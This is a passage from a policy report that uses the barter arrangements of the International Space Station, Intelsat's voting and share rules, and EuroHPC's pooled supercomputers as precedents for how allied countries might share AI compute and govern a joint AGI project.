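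The agencies could settle this way because each owed the other something and they could agree on a package without pricing every item exactly. Debts among several partners would be harder to cancel without a common unit of account. Even between two parties, restoring the balance of barter agreements was generally very difficult and slow, according to Veldhuyzen. The 2000 amendment also shows the lead party's advantage in such talks. NASA could change the requirements for the whole station, and ESA then had to negotiate how much of the extra cost it would recover.

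ESA avoided paying NASA in cash, but its Columbus laboratory reached orbit more than five years late. The agencies' 1998 schedule had it in orbit by October 2002, but the Shuttle did not take it up until February 2008. One reason for the delay was the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003, which set back the station's assembly and imposed costs on every partner.

### Paying with Orion modules and cargo flights

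ESA later paid its share of the operating costs with service modules for Orion, NASA's spacecraft for carrying crews beyond low Earth orbit. The modules provide propulsion and power. ESA could therefore keep using the station by helping NASA with a different programme. A member of an AI partnership could likewise pay for computing time with something unrelated to the data centre, such as staff to test models, if the supplier wanted it.

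The arrangement works less well when the contributor has nothing suitable to offer. European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* (2026) reports that in October 2025 ESA invited bids to deliver up to 5,000 kilograms of cargo to the station by 2028. The requirements effectively forced ESA to admit American bidders, and the most likely choice was Cygnus, a spacecraft made by the American company Northrop Grumman. ESA would then have met its obligation to NASA by paying an American supplier with European money, which barter was supposed to avoid.

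ESA cancelled the call in December, and in January 2026 it announced a revised arrangement with NASA. The new terms reduce how much commercial transport ESA must provide and let it pay partly with cargo vehicles that European companies are developing. ESA's member states have funded demonstration flights to the station by two providers, due by mid-2029, and have promised to buy four more flights if those succeed. European Spaceflight expects the four later flights to be part of the deal. ESA has only outlined the terms, but they appear to shift some of the schedule risk to NASA, which would be relying on unproven vehicles.

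### Benefits of barter, and the risks of depending on a partner

Barter can save money for both sides when each already makes what the other needs. ESA gave Russia a computer system for its service module, adapted from the one ESA was building for Columbus and for its own cargo vehicle. In return, Russia gave ESA docking equipment for the cargo vehicle. Russia had long experience of docking spacecraft, and ESA would have spent considerably more developing the equipment on its own than it spent supplying the computers.

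Payment in kind also keeps public money at home. When NASA wanted a Super Guppy, a large transport aircraft that Airbus used, ESA paid Airbus for one and in return received room for 450 kilograms of cargo on the Shuttle. By 2010, according to Veldhuyzen, European companies had developed more than 30 per cent of the station's pressurised volume, counting modules built for NASA. A government may spend more on a domestic contract than it would have paid its partner in cash, but parliaments may approve the spending more readily when it creates work for their own industries.

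The drawback is that the contributor depends on its partner's schedule and decisions. In March 1997 ESA agreed to supply laboratory equipment for NASA in return for research facilities on the station and two astronaut flights before Columbus was in place. Delays meant that ESA received the facilities only after Columbus had reached orbit, when it needed them much less. Veldhuyzen writes that such delays almost defeated the purpose of some exchanges.

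A partner can also cancel the project. The X-38 was NASA's prototype for a vehicle that could bring the station's crew back to Earth. In July 1999, ESA agreed to provide hardware, software and engineering help, and NASA was to launch the test vehicle and share the flight data. This was a joint project rather than a barter, but ESA saw it as a step towards a barter deal on the final vehicle. On 12 August 2002, three weeks after the agencies had settled the Columbus exchange, NASA told ESA that it had ended the X-38 programme and gave notice that it would terminate their agreement, as a clause in the agreement allowed.

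A supplier paid in cash has usually received some money by the time a customer cancels. ESA was instead expecting flight data and a further deal, and both depended on NASA continuing the programme. In the Columbus exchange, the agencies had turned the cancelled refrigerators into a credit for ESA because they still had other obligations to each other. An ally that contributes to a compute project before receiving anything could protect itself by agreeing in advance on what it will get if the lead country cancels.

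### What does not carry over to compute

The long gaps between delivery and repayment would be much more costly if allies were repaid in compute. The Columbus laboratory was still useful when it reached orbit five years late. But suppose an ally supplied land and electricity worth $7.2 million in return for a promise of 720,000 GPU-hours on a particular chip. If the price of an hour on that chip fell by 30 per cent a year, the promised hours would be worth only about $1.2 million after five years. The ally would need either quick repayment or a promise of more hours as the price fell.

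Fixed percentages would also be harder to justify for a shared cluster. Europe's 8.3 per cent share comes from hardware that stays attached to the station and keeps working. A country that supplied 8.3 per cent of a cluster's capacity would supply a smaller fraction within a year or two as other members added faster chips, even if its own chips still worked. Members would have to keep investing to maintain their shares or let the shares change.

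Finally, a cloud provider can suspend an ally's account remotely with little loss to itself, because it can give the same chips to another customer almost at once. The station's partners had strong reasons not to disable one another's equipment. The Columbus laboratory relies on power from NASA's part of the station, but NASA has the right to use 46.7 per cent of the laboratory's experiment space, so shutting it down would also harm NASA's research. The computers that ESA built for the Russian service module help to guide and control the entire station. ESA can also refuse to apply a disputed decision to its own modules. An ally with chips on its own territory could do something similar, but one that only rents access to chips in another country could withhold only its future contributions.

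## Intelsat: a shared system first managed by one member

Intelsat owned the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding agreement of 1964 gave shares to nineteen countries, most of them European. An American company managed the network until 1979, when the organisation's own staff took over. Intelsat is therefore a useful precedent for allies who would accept American management of a joint AI project at first but want a larger role later. Unlike the space station's partners, Intelsat's members paid in money, and from 1973 they recalculated each member's share every year.

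### American aims and a European bloc

After the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They proposed a moon landing and, because the United States already led in communications satellites, a global satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the AI research group Forethought, gives two further motives for the satellite system. Washington wanted to bring satellite links to developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, which handled almost all American international telephone calls and was planning its own system. Most of those calls were between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

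Congress responded in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Comsat was a private company, with half its shares reserved for communications companies and half for the general public, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The law required it to build the system together with other countries.

The United States could have tried to sign a separate deal with each country. AT&T traditionally negotiated directly with foreign governments, and the first talks about the satellites, in September 1962, were with Britain and Canada, which had requested them. But Forethought describes no American attempt to turn such talks into bilateral agreements. The US government had committed to an international system before it had any serious plan for how one would work.

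European governments met three times in 1963 to decide whether and how to join. They considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and decided to negotiate as a group for the best terms they could get. This also suited the United States, because negotiating with one bloc was faster than dealing with each country separately. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. They kept the United Nations and developing countries out, expecting them to demand one vote per country. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* lists delegates from seventeen countries at the final conference, held in Washington from 21 to 24 July 1964.

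### Comsat's majority and its limits

The governments opened the interim agreement for signature that August. Its text is in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each government signed the main agreement, and either it or a telecommunications body it chose signed a second one on money and operations. Comsat signed the second for the United States, and the post office signed it for Germany.

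Each member had a quota that set its votes and its share of the costs and ownership. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. Comsat's quota was 61 per cent, so it owed $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost. Britain's was 8.4 per cent, so it owed $16.8 million. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, but the list attached to the agreement has 61.0.

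A committee of the larger members governed the system. It was supposed to seek unanimity, but failing that it could take most decisions by a simple majority, which Comsat had by itself. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, user charges and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. Comsat had 61 of the 100 votes, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. Comsat therefore needed 12.5 votes from the other members, who had only 39 between them and could not act without Comsat.

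Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 points, so Comsat also needed some European votes. But if the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for certain decisions on satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch, but they could not block it if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States.

The agreement also protected the American majority as new members joined. Newcomers could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, and every original member's quota would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore not fall below 50.6 per cent. Newcomers' votes also counted towards the extra 12.5 points, so Comsat could need less European support once they joined.

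Comsat was the largest shareholder and the manager. It prepared budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose most contractors, though the committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000. If bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Comsat and the committee were to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties, but this did not cover launchers, in which the United States had a monopoly among members.

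Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but this may be partly because the other members depended on the leading country, as with the space station. The system was soon working. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, and the satellite was in orbit by April 1965. The network reached every continent in 1969, about two years later than planned.

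### Shares that follow use

The permanent agreements came into force on 12 February 1973. The main one is the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), and a separate operating agreement contains the financial rules. Intelsat became the owner of the satellites, which its members had owned jointly.

Each member's investment share now equalled its percentage of all members' use of the network, with a minimum of 0.05 per cent. Every year on 1 March, Intelsat recalculated the shares from the charges members incurred over the previous six months. A member whose share had grown paid for the increase, and one whose share had shrunk got money back.

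Suppose a member's use rises from 4 to 6 per cent of the total when Intelsat's assets, after depreciation and debts, are worth $300 million. The member must pay Intelsat 2 per cent of that, or $6 million, and Intelsat passes the money to the members whose shares have fallen.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use and investment | 4% | 6% |
| Stake in assets worth $300 million | $12 million | $18 million |
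| Contribution to a new $50 million satellite programme | $2 million | $3 million |
| Receipts when Intelsat pays its investors $25 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Vote on the board | 4% | 6% |

The member also paid for the capacity it used, at the same rate as every other user. Its vote rose in step with its investment only if all of its use counted towards votes. International calls counted, but most domestic services did not. A member that did not want to invest more could ask to keep a smaller share, provided other members agreed to take up the difference.

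Intelsat therefore applied one formula to everyone, but each member paid a different amount. Costs roughly followed benefits, as Olson and Zeckhauser had proposed, and members did not have to renegotiate whenever their needs changed. The operating agreement also required Intelsat to settle accounts with as few transfers of money as possible. Through netting, for example, a member that owed $6 million for a larger share and was due $1.5 million as an investor could pay just the $4.5 million difference.

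A pool of shared compute could use the same formula, but members' shares would be much less stable. Telephone traffic changes gradually, whereas a country might use very little compute for a year and then train a large model in three months. If the training fell within the six months that counted, the country's share might jump from 4 to 20 per cent. It would have to buy a large stake in the chips, then sell it back for less when its use dropped, because the chips would have lost value. Using more compute would also bring more votes, which could encourage members to run unnecessary jobs. Averaging use over several years would reduce both problems.

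The formula would also not give a member credit for supplying electricity, land or staff. Intelsat accepted payment only in dollars or currencies freely convertible into dollars. To give that credit, the members of a compute pool would have to agree on what the electricity, land or staff was worth and count that amount as money invested.

### The vote and the handover after 1973

Each governor on the new board normally represented one large member or a group of smaller ones, with votes based on their investment shares. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. If Comsat accounted for half the system's use, it would supply half the capital but cast only 40 per cent of the votes. The other governors would divide the remaining 10 percentage points equally, which helped the smaller members most.

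Important decisions needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40 per cent of the votes, Comsat could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to stop a decision by the second route. An assembly of all the member governments, with one vote each, dealt with general policy and amendments to the main agreement.

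Comsat continued the technical work under a six-year contract, following the board's policies, while a secretary general handled other administrative work. The agreement set a deadline for each step of the transfer. The board had to begin studying permanent arrangements within one year and report within four, and the assembly had to approve a structure within five. A director general was to take office by the end of 1976, supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract, and then take over the management. Comsat's role ended in 1979. Even then, the director general was supposed to contract out technical work as far as practical, so Intelsat did not have to reproduce all of Comsat's expertise.

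### What the United States gained and gave up

Under Intelsat, the United States successfully pushed for satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, which worked with simpler ground stations and suited both developing countries and the American military. Other members supplied 39 per cent of the initial capital. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Forethought also credits Intelsat with spreading American influence in developing countries, but that influence had many other sources, so Intelsat's contribution is hard to separate.

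In return, the United States gave up its majority and Comsat's role as manager. It also had to accept that other countries could set up separate satellite systems, which it had wanted to prevent. The 1973 agreement only required members to consult Intelsat first, and Intelsat could only make recommendations. Regional systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete as well, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

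The most important term for the transfer was the 1964 agreement's requirement that the committee report on a permanent arrangement by 1 January 1969 and that the United States call a conference within three months. The permanent arrangement had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. The Europeans wanted this promise because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power later. American negotiators saw the promise as a concession they had to make in return for early control.

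Despite the promise, the transfer was slow. The interim agreement remained in force until the members replaced it, which kept the satellites working but also let the United States keep its majority while the talks continued. The conference opened on time in February 1969. The new agreement was meant to be in force by January 1970, but it took three years longer. Japan and Australia, which the United States had brought in as a counterweight to Europe, proposed the compromise that negotiators used to draft the final text.

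The United States could also have blocked the new agreement, which needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. Comsat held more than half of the quotas, so the others could not meet the quota requirement without it. The deadlines and the rules for valuing members' stakes made the transfer orderly, but it still depended on American willingness to give up control. The United States was probably more willing because it had already settled the early choices that mattered most to it.

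### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this history. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It supports an international project only tentatively, calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Of the designs that different groups have proposed for joint AI development, this one follows Intelsat most closely.

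The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join later. Companies and other countries could join by buying shares.

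The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for larger training runs. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies would have no vote. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board. The eight smaller founders would average just under 2 per cent each, so the smallest might not get a seat if they invested in proportion to the size of their economies.

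| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | In line with use, up to 40% | 52% |
| Votes for ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Two-thirds, or all but three governors | Simple majority |
| Votes for major decisions | 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote | Two-thirds, or all but three governors | Two-thirds, plus two-thirds of the founders |
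| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then a director general | AI companies under contract |

Major decisions would include when to release a model and what values to train into it. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block any of these decisions, but to pass one it would need five other founders to agree. The five-founder requirement appears in Forethought's main text but not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

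The omission could let the United States take every major decision alone. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, countries would hold no more than 78 per cent of the shares, and the United States' 52 per cent would be at least two-thirds of that. This would be enough if only shares with voting rights counted. Requiring the founders' consent would prevent the United States from deciding alone, so that requirement belongs in the treaty.

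The project would pay one or more AI companies to develop its models, using perhaps three or ten times as much compute as they would otherwise use. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

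Members would also agree not to train rival frontier models. Under the draft treaty, they would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a limit the project could change. They would have to let the project check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. Non-member countries that accepted the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused.

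The draft allows members to contribute goods and services as well as money, but it does not explain how to value them. Because shares and votes both depend on investment, a high valuation of Dutch chip-making equipment or Canadian electricity would give those countries more influence and profit. The members would need to settle the valuation rules before dividing the shares.

### Objections to the plan

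The United States might refuse to join. It already has most of the world's compute and the leading companies, and the plan would give foreign leaders a way to shut down data centres on American soil. Forethought replies that the United States would keep control of most decisions, share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also pressure it by withholding chip-making equipment or threatening to sell to China.

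Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today. It expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear being left powerless. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as an important technology comparable to electricity than to expect a sudden leap. The case for joining would then rest more on sharing costs, a weaker reason to accept foreign control over the off switch. In the 1960s, the United States chose an international system for its own reasons, without substantial pressure from allies.

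Sharing the technology with more countries also creates more opportunities for theft. AGI would have far greater military uses than communications satellites, and American law might restrict what the project could share. Intelsat had trouble obtaining information about military satellites because of American arms-export rules. In 2025, Forethought suggested limiting membership to the Five Eyes, which already exchange secrets, or giving full access only to a small group of founders. The 2026 plan includes four founders from outside the Five Eyes, so it relies more on strong security and splitting the weights.

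Splitting the weights would protect them best while nobody was using them. Once the founders agreed to decrypt and run a model, a government that controlled the data centre might be able to copy it or disable the off switch. Forethought says the weights should be split only "if technically feasible", and its plan's protection against an American takeover depends heavily on whether splitting them is feasible.

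The comparison with satellites has other weaknesses. Governments paid for much of the early satellite technology, and the US government controlled all the launchers, whereas private companies lead AI development. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as costs and military importance grow, but accepts that their late involvement could make a project harder to set up. The United States also depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought points out that this gives allies more bargaining power and the United States more reason to cooperate, though it could slow negotiations.

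The handover may be the hardest part of Intelsat to repeat. The United States agreed to renegotiate when it expected its lead to shrink. Forethought recognises that the United States would be less willing to do so if it expected its lead in AI to grow. The draft treaty sets a deadline for a permanent agreement of 2045 or five years after the project develops AGI, whichever comes first. By then the United States could be much stronger than its partners, and they might have little to offer in return for a larger vote. Allies who want to gain power later would do better to write the new voting shares and the date of the change into the first agreement.

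## EuroHPC: jointly bought supercomputers and shares of computing time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU created in 2018, buys supercomputers and divides their computing time among the governments that paid for them. EuroHPC bases each member's share on how much it pays, whereas Intelsat based shares on how much each member used the satellites. Allies who want to share compute could copy many of EuroHPC's rules directly, but they would lack the EU budget, which pays for up to half of each large machine.

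### Members, votes and money

As of December 2026, three Council of the EU regulations set EuroHPC's rules. The main one is *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to training AI models with staff who help start-ups and researchers use it. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) took effect on 20 January 2026 and added much larger "AI gigafactories".

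Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC's members are the EU (represented by the European Commission), the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey are also members if they are associated with one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC, meaning they have an agreement with the EU to take part in it. Other associated countries can join later, as the United Kingdom has done. Two industry associations are members without a vote.

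The EU can contribute up to €4.12 billion, up from €3.08 billion before the 2026 amendment, and the member countries must contribute at least as much. The EU money comes from Horizon Europe (research), Digital Europe (computing infrastructure and skills) and a smaller programme for networks. The industry associations and their members must add at least €900 million.

The Commission casts half of the governing board's votes on the EU's behalf. How the countries divide the other half depends on the decision.

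| Decision | How the countries divide their half | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, new members, access rules | Equally | The EU, plus half of the countries' votes |
| Which machines to buy and who hosts them | EU countries only | The EU, plus 55% of those countries with 65% of their population |
| Orders for a particular machine, and its later sale | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |

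Suppose three countries pay 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the national contributions to a machine. They have 30, 12.5 and 7.5 votes, and the EU has 50. The EU and the first country together have 80 votes, which is enough to choose the supplier. The EU and the other two have only 70, so the first country can block the choice. The Commission can veto any of these decisions but always needs the support of some of the countries to approve one. By contrast, Comsat could take most decisions alone in Intelsat's early years.

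### From a call to a working machine

CSC, Finland's national computing centre, runs EuroHPC's LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani for a group of eleven countries. EuroHPC bought LUMI under a 2018 regulation, which still governs that purchase. The current rules apply to LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, which CSC will host in the same data centre.

The process begins with a call for countries to offer a site. The host must be in the EU, and a country that already has a large EuroHPC machine normally waits five years before it can bid for the next one. The board compares the quality of the data centres, the experience of the hosts and the total cost over the machine's life. The government or governments behind each bid must prove that they will pay whatever the EU does not.

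The winning host signs an agreement with EuroHPC before anyone orders the machine. The agreement covers the quality of service, how computing time is counted, and what happens to the machine at the end of its life. The host must have its operating costs and users' computing time audited, and report to the board by 31 January each year. Disputes go to the Court of Justice of the EU. Allies without a common court would have to choose an arbitrator.

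EuroHPC then buys the machine, and the EU receives computing time in proportion to what it paid.

| Type of machine | Most the EU can pay | Owner | Most time the EU can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end or designed for AI | 50% of purchase and operating costs | EuroHPC | 50% |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and operating costs | EuroHPC and the host's side jointly | 35% |
| For industry | 35% of purchase cost | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | 35% |

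The host country or group receives the rest of the computing time and divides it as its members agree. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer a high-end or AI machine to the host, which pays for its remaining value. It can also sell the machine, or scrap it and split the cost with the host.

Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers, reported on 1 September 2026 in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) that EuroHPC had signed the contract for LUMI-AI with the supplier, Bull. Only six of LUMI's eleven countries are paying for the new machine: Finland, Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Czechia. EuroHPC therefore has one legal framework for all its members but a separate group of countries for each machine, so a government can skip a machine without leaving the organisation.

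### What LUMI's members receive

Half of LUMI's computing time belongs to EuroHPC, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, and the eleven countries divide the other half based on how much each contributed. If all of LUMI's 10,240 GPUs ran nonstop for a year, they would provide 89.7 million GPU-hours, of which the countries would receive 44.9 million.

Czechia's share of LUMI is more than 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, according to *Europe's most powerful supercomputer is fully available*, from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations. That is about 2.5 per cent of the total, or slightly more if maintenance time is excluded from the total. Sweden paid about 3.5 per cent of the funding and reserves a corresponding share for Swedish research, according to NAISS's *LUMI Sweden*. Sigma2 estimated Norway's share at 2 per cent before the machine was running.

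| Recipient | Share of LUMI | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | 50% | 44.9 million |
| Sweden | About 3.5% | 3.1 million |
| Czechia | About 2.5% | 2.2 million |
| Norway | About 2% | 1.8 million |
| The other eight countries together | About 42% | 37.8 million |

Czechia's allocation equals about 250 GPUs running all year, or the whole of LUMI for nine days. If the host's scheduling allows it, Czech researchers can use thousands of GPUs at once for a short time, which is why a small country might prefer a share of a large machine to a small machine of its own.

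Each country decides how to distribute its own share. Czech academics, for example, apply through IT4Innovations' regular competitions. The Netherlands needed the approval of LUMI's strategic committee to join as the eleventh country. Under the 2021 regulation, a host also needs the Commission's agreement to invite a newcomer. The newcomer's contribution cannot reduce the EU's share of time, so its time has to come from the other countries' shares.

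EuroHPC awards its half of the computing time after experts review the proposals, and up to 20 per cent of that half can go to companies. Public bodies pay nothing, and small firms can get free time for innovation, but companies otherwise pay market prices for commercial work. On machines designed for AI, the 2024 amendment allows only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that are in line with EU values. This condition on users is much weaker than the safety obligations allies might want, because it does not require anyone to test the finished model or secure its weights.

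### Countries outside the EU

Norway, Iceland and Switzerland have shares of LUMI. To join EuroHPC, a country outside the EU must first associate with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. It must then apply to the board, accept the statutes in writing, explain how its national strategy fits EuroHPC's aims, and contribute to the funding. The United Kingdom joined in 2024, after associating with Horizon Europe.

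Researchers and companies in countries associated with either programme can apply for the EU's share of computing time on machines that EuroHPC has acquired since 2020. Their governments can get a national share by joining EuroHPC and helping to pay for a machine, as Norway has done. Grants are more restricted, because a country has to be associated with the programme that funds them.

Members outside the EU cannot host a supercomputer, even if their electricity is cheap, and have no vote on what to buy or where to put it. They do vote on orders for a machine they help fund. An alliance that copied these rules would benefit less from its members' different resources. Norway, for example, could contribute money to a cluster but not a site with hydroelectric power.

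Gigafactories have stricter rules. The company or public body that leads a bid must have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control. Firms from outside the member countries may join a bid if their participation does not threaten EU security or autonomy. Their government can make joining easier by signing a cooperation agreement with EuroHPC, which also determines whether the country's companies may use the sites. If Canada and Japan each signed one, EuroHPC would remain a pooled organisation for its members and also become the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement for outsiders.

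### How EuroHPC counts contributions in kind

A host contributes in kind by running the machine. EuroHPC counts the electricity, staff and other operating costs that the host has paid, minus anything that EuroHPC or another EU programme has reimbursed. If running a machine costs €20 million in a year and EuroHPC pays €10 million, the host country's contribution in kind is the other €10 million. Participants in research projects likewise count their eligible costs minus any public grants. Subtracting the grants prevents two members from claiming credit for the same money.

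The host calculates these costs using its normal accounting methods and the relevant national and international standards. An independent auditor appointed by the host, or the country's audit authority, then certifies them. EuroHPC can check the valuation method if the certificate leaves doubts, and can audit it if the doubts remain. Members report the value of the previous year's contributions by 31 January. Contributions in kind to a supercomputer also earn votes, but only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance.

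This method is easy to check because every figure comes from accounts, but it gives hosts more credit for having higher costs. Suppose two hosts run identical machines that draw 10 megawatts all year. One pays €50 per megawatt-hour and the other €150, so their electricity bills are €4.4 million and €13.1 million. If EuroHPC reimburses half, the second host can report a contribution three times as large for the same service. The board can limit the problem by choosing hosts with low total costs, but an alliance that accepted contributions from every member would not have that protection.

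The Council of the EU decided in 2026 that a country may give EuroHPC extra time on its own machines, mainly for start-ups and small firms, but that this time does not count as a contribution in kind. EuroHPC therefore has a method for certifying costs but none for comparing the value of computing time with that of staff or safety tests. For gigafactories, votes and computing time are given only in return for money.

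EuroHPC has clearer penalties for missed payments than the space station, whose partners meet to discuss the problem. If a EuroHPC member fails to pay, the executive director sets a deadline. If the member misses it, the board meets to decide whether to expel the member or take other measures, and the member loses its votes until it pays. The other members do not have to cover the debt. But this procedure applies only to money. If contributions in kind are late or missing, the Commission can reduce or suspend the EU's funding for EuroHPC, which would also hurt members that had met their obligations.

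### The delayed gigafactories

A gigafactory is meant to train and run the largest AI models. According to the 2026 amendment, these models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. If Jupiter's 24,000 GPUs are the benchmark, that means 72,000 to 96,000 GPUs, slightly fewer than the estimate for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2025.

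The EU pays for a much smaller part of a gigafactory than of a supercomputer. It can cover up to 17 per cent of the investment in computing infrastructure, and one or more countries must at least match its contribution. A consortium, usually led by companies, pays the rest and all the operating costs. For infrastructure worth €3 billion, the EU and the host country might pay €510 million each and the consortium €1.98 billion. The EU and the country would each receive 17 per cent of the computing time. Instead of paying for the equipment, they can promise to buy computing time of the same value.

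EuroHPC opened the competition for up to seven AI gigafactory sites on 30 July 2026. The Commission hopes for €10 billion of public money, from the EU and national governments, and at least €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the amount already committed at only about €1 billion. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing the news site Reporter, says most of the EU's part depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which governments have yet to agree on.

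| Step | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Competition opens | First quarter of 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Bids due for the larger sites | 12 November 2026 | 30 December 2026 |
| Bids due for medium-sized sites | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| First winners chosen | End of 2025 | Early 2027 |

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives the new deadline for the larger sites, and ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) gives the one for medium-sized sites. ECO also reports the Commission's reply from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who called the delay "very regrettable" but said that countries had asked for more time to arrange funding and contracts for projects worth billions. She added that the Commission had expected four or five bidders but received 77 proposals for 60 locations.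 She hoped the first projects could start within a year.

Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias (*Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*) that some national parliaments still had to approve the spending. The delay therefore comes partly from paying jointly. EuroHPC can draft one set of rules, but each government has to fit its contribution into its own budget year, and companies will hesitate to commit before the governments do. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional.

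Some bidders have doubts about demand and costs that more time will not resolve. According to Fakti.bg, they question whether enough European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The competition requires an equal split between training and running models, while industry experts estimate that training makes up 30 per cent of current demand and running models 70 per cent. The bidders also note that public money covers the chips but not the buildings, software, staff or electricity. If those cost another €2 billion in the €3 billion example, the public side would pay about 20 per cent of the total and receive 34 per cent of the computing time. These terms favour governments but may put off investors.

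The EU also depends on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning consortia obtain hardware, and presents these letters as part of its recent trade deal with the United States. So even when European governments pool their money, they still need the US government's permission to get the chips.

### Speed and fairness

EuroHPC's ordinary supercomputers have also been slow to arrive by the standards of the AI industry. The rules for AI factories took effect on 9 July 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1732* (2024). The contract for LUMI-AI came almost 26 months later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 24 months as the typical time for an American data centre to go from approval to running chips. The two periods cover different stages, but LUMI-AI still has to be built after the contract.

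Gigafactories could take much longer. If a site won approval in early 2027 and needed the 42 months that the same researchers give for Germany, it would open in mid-2030. EuroHPC must own its part of the equipment, or buy time on it, for at least five years, but its mandate ends in December 2033. The agreement for each site would therefore have to specify who takes over the EU's rights after that.

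Upgrading existing machines could save time. Under the 2021 rules, EuroHPC could upgrade a machine only once, and the host had to apply within three years of its selection. The 2024 amendment removed both limits. An AI factory can also expand into a gigafactory, with earlier public funding counted towards the new total. Allies in a hurry could start by adding chips to sites that already have power and permits.

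Dividing computing time in proportion to contributions favours richer countries, but the EU's half of each large machine offsets much of that advantage. Bulgaria did not pay for LUMI, but its researchers can apply for any of the 44.9 million GPU-hours that EuroHPC distributes. If they won 1 per cent of them, they would get about 450,000 free hours a year. Countries with stronger universities will probably win more often. The board therefore has to monitor how much of the EU's time goes to each country, and it can propose training or other support for those that receive little.

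Poorer EU countries can also pay their contributions with money from the EU's regional development funds, which EuroHPC counts as a national contribution. The 2026 amendment let them use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund as well, but they had to transfer it by 31 August 2026, so governments that missed that date can no longer use that fund for a gigafactory.

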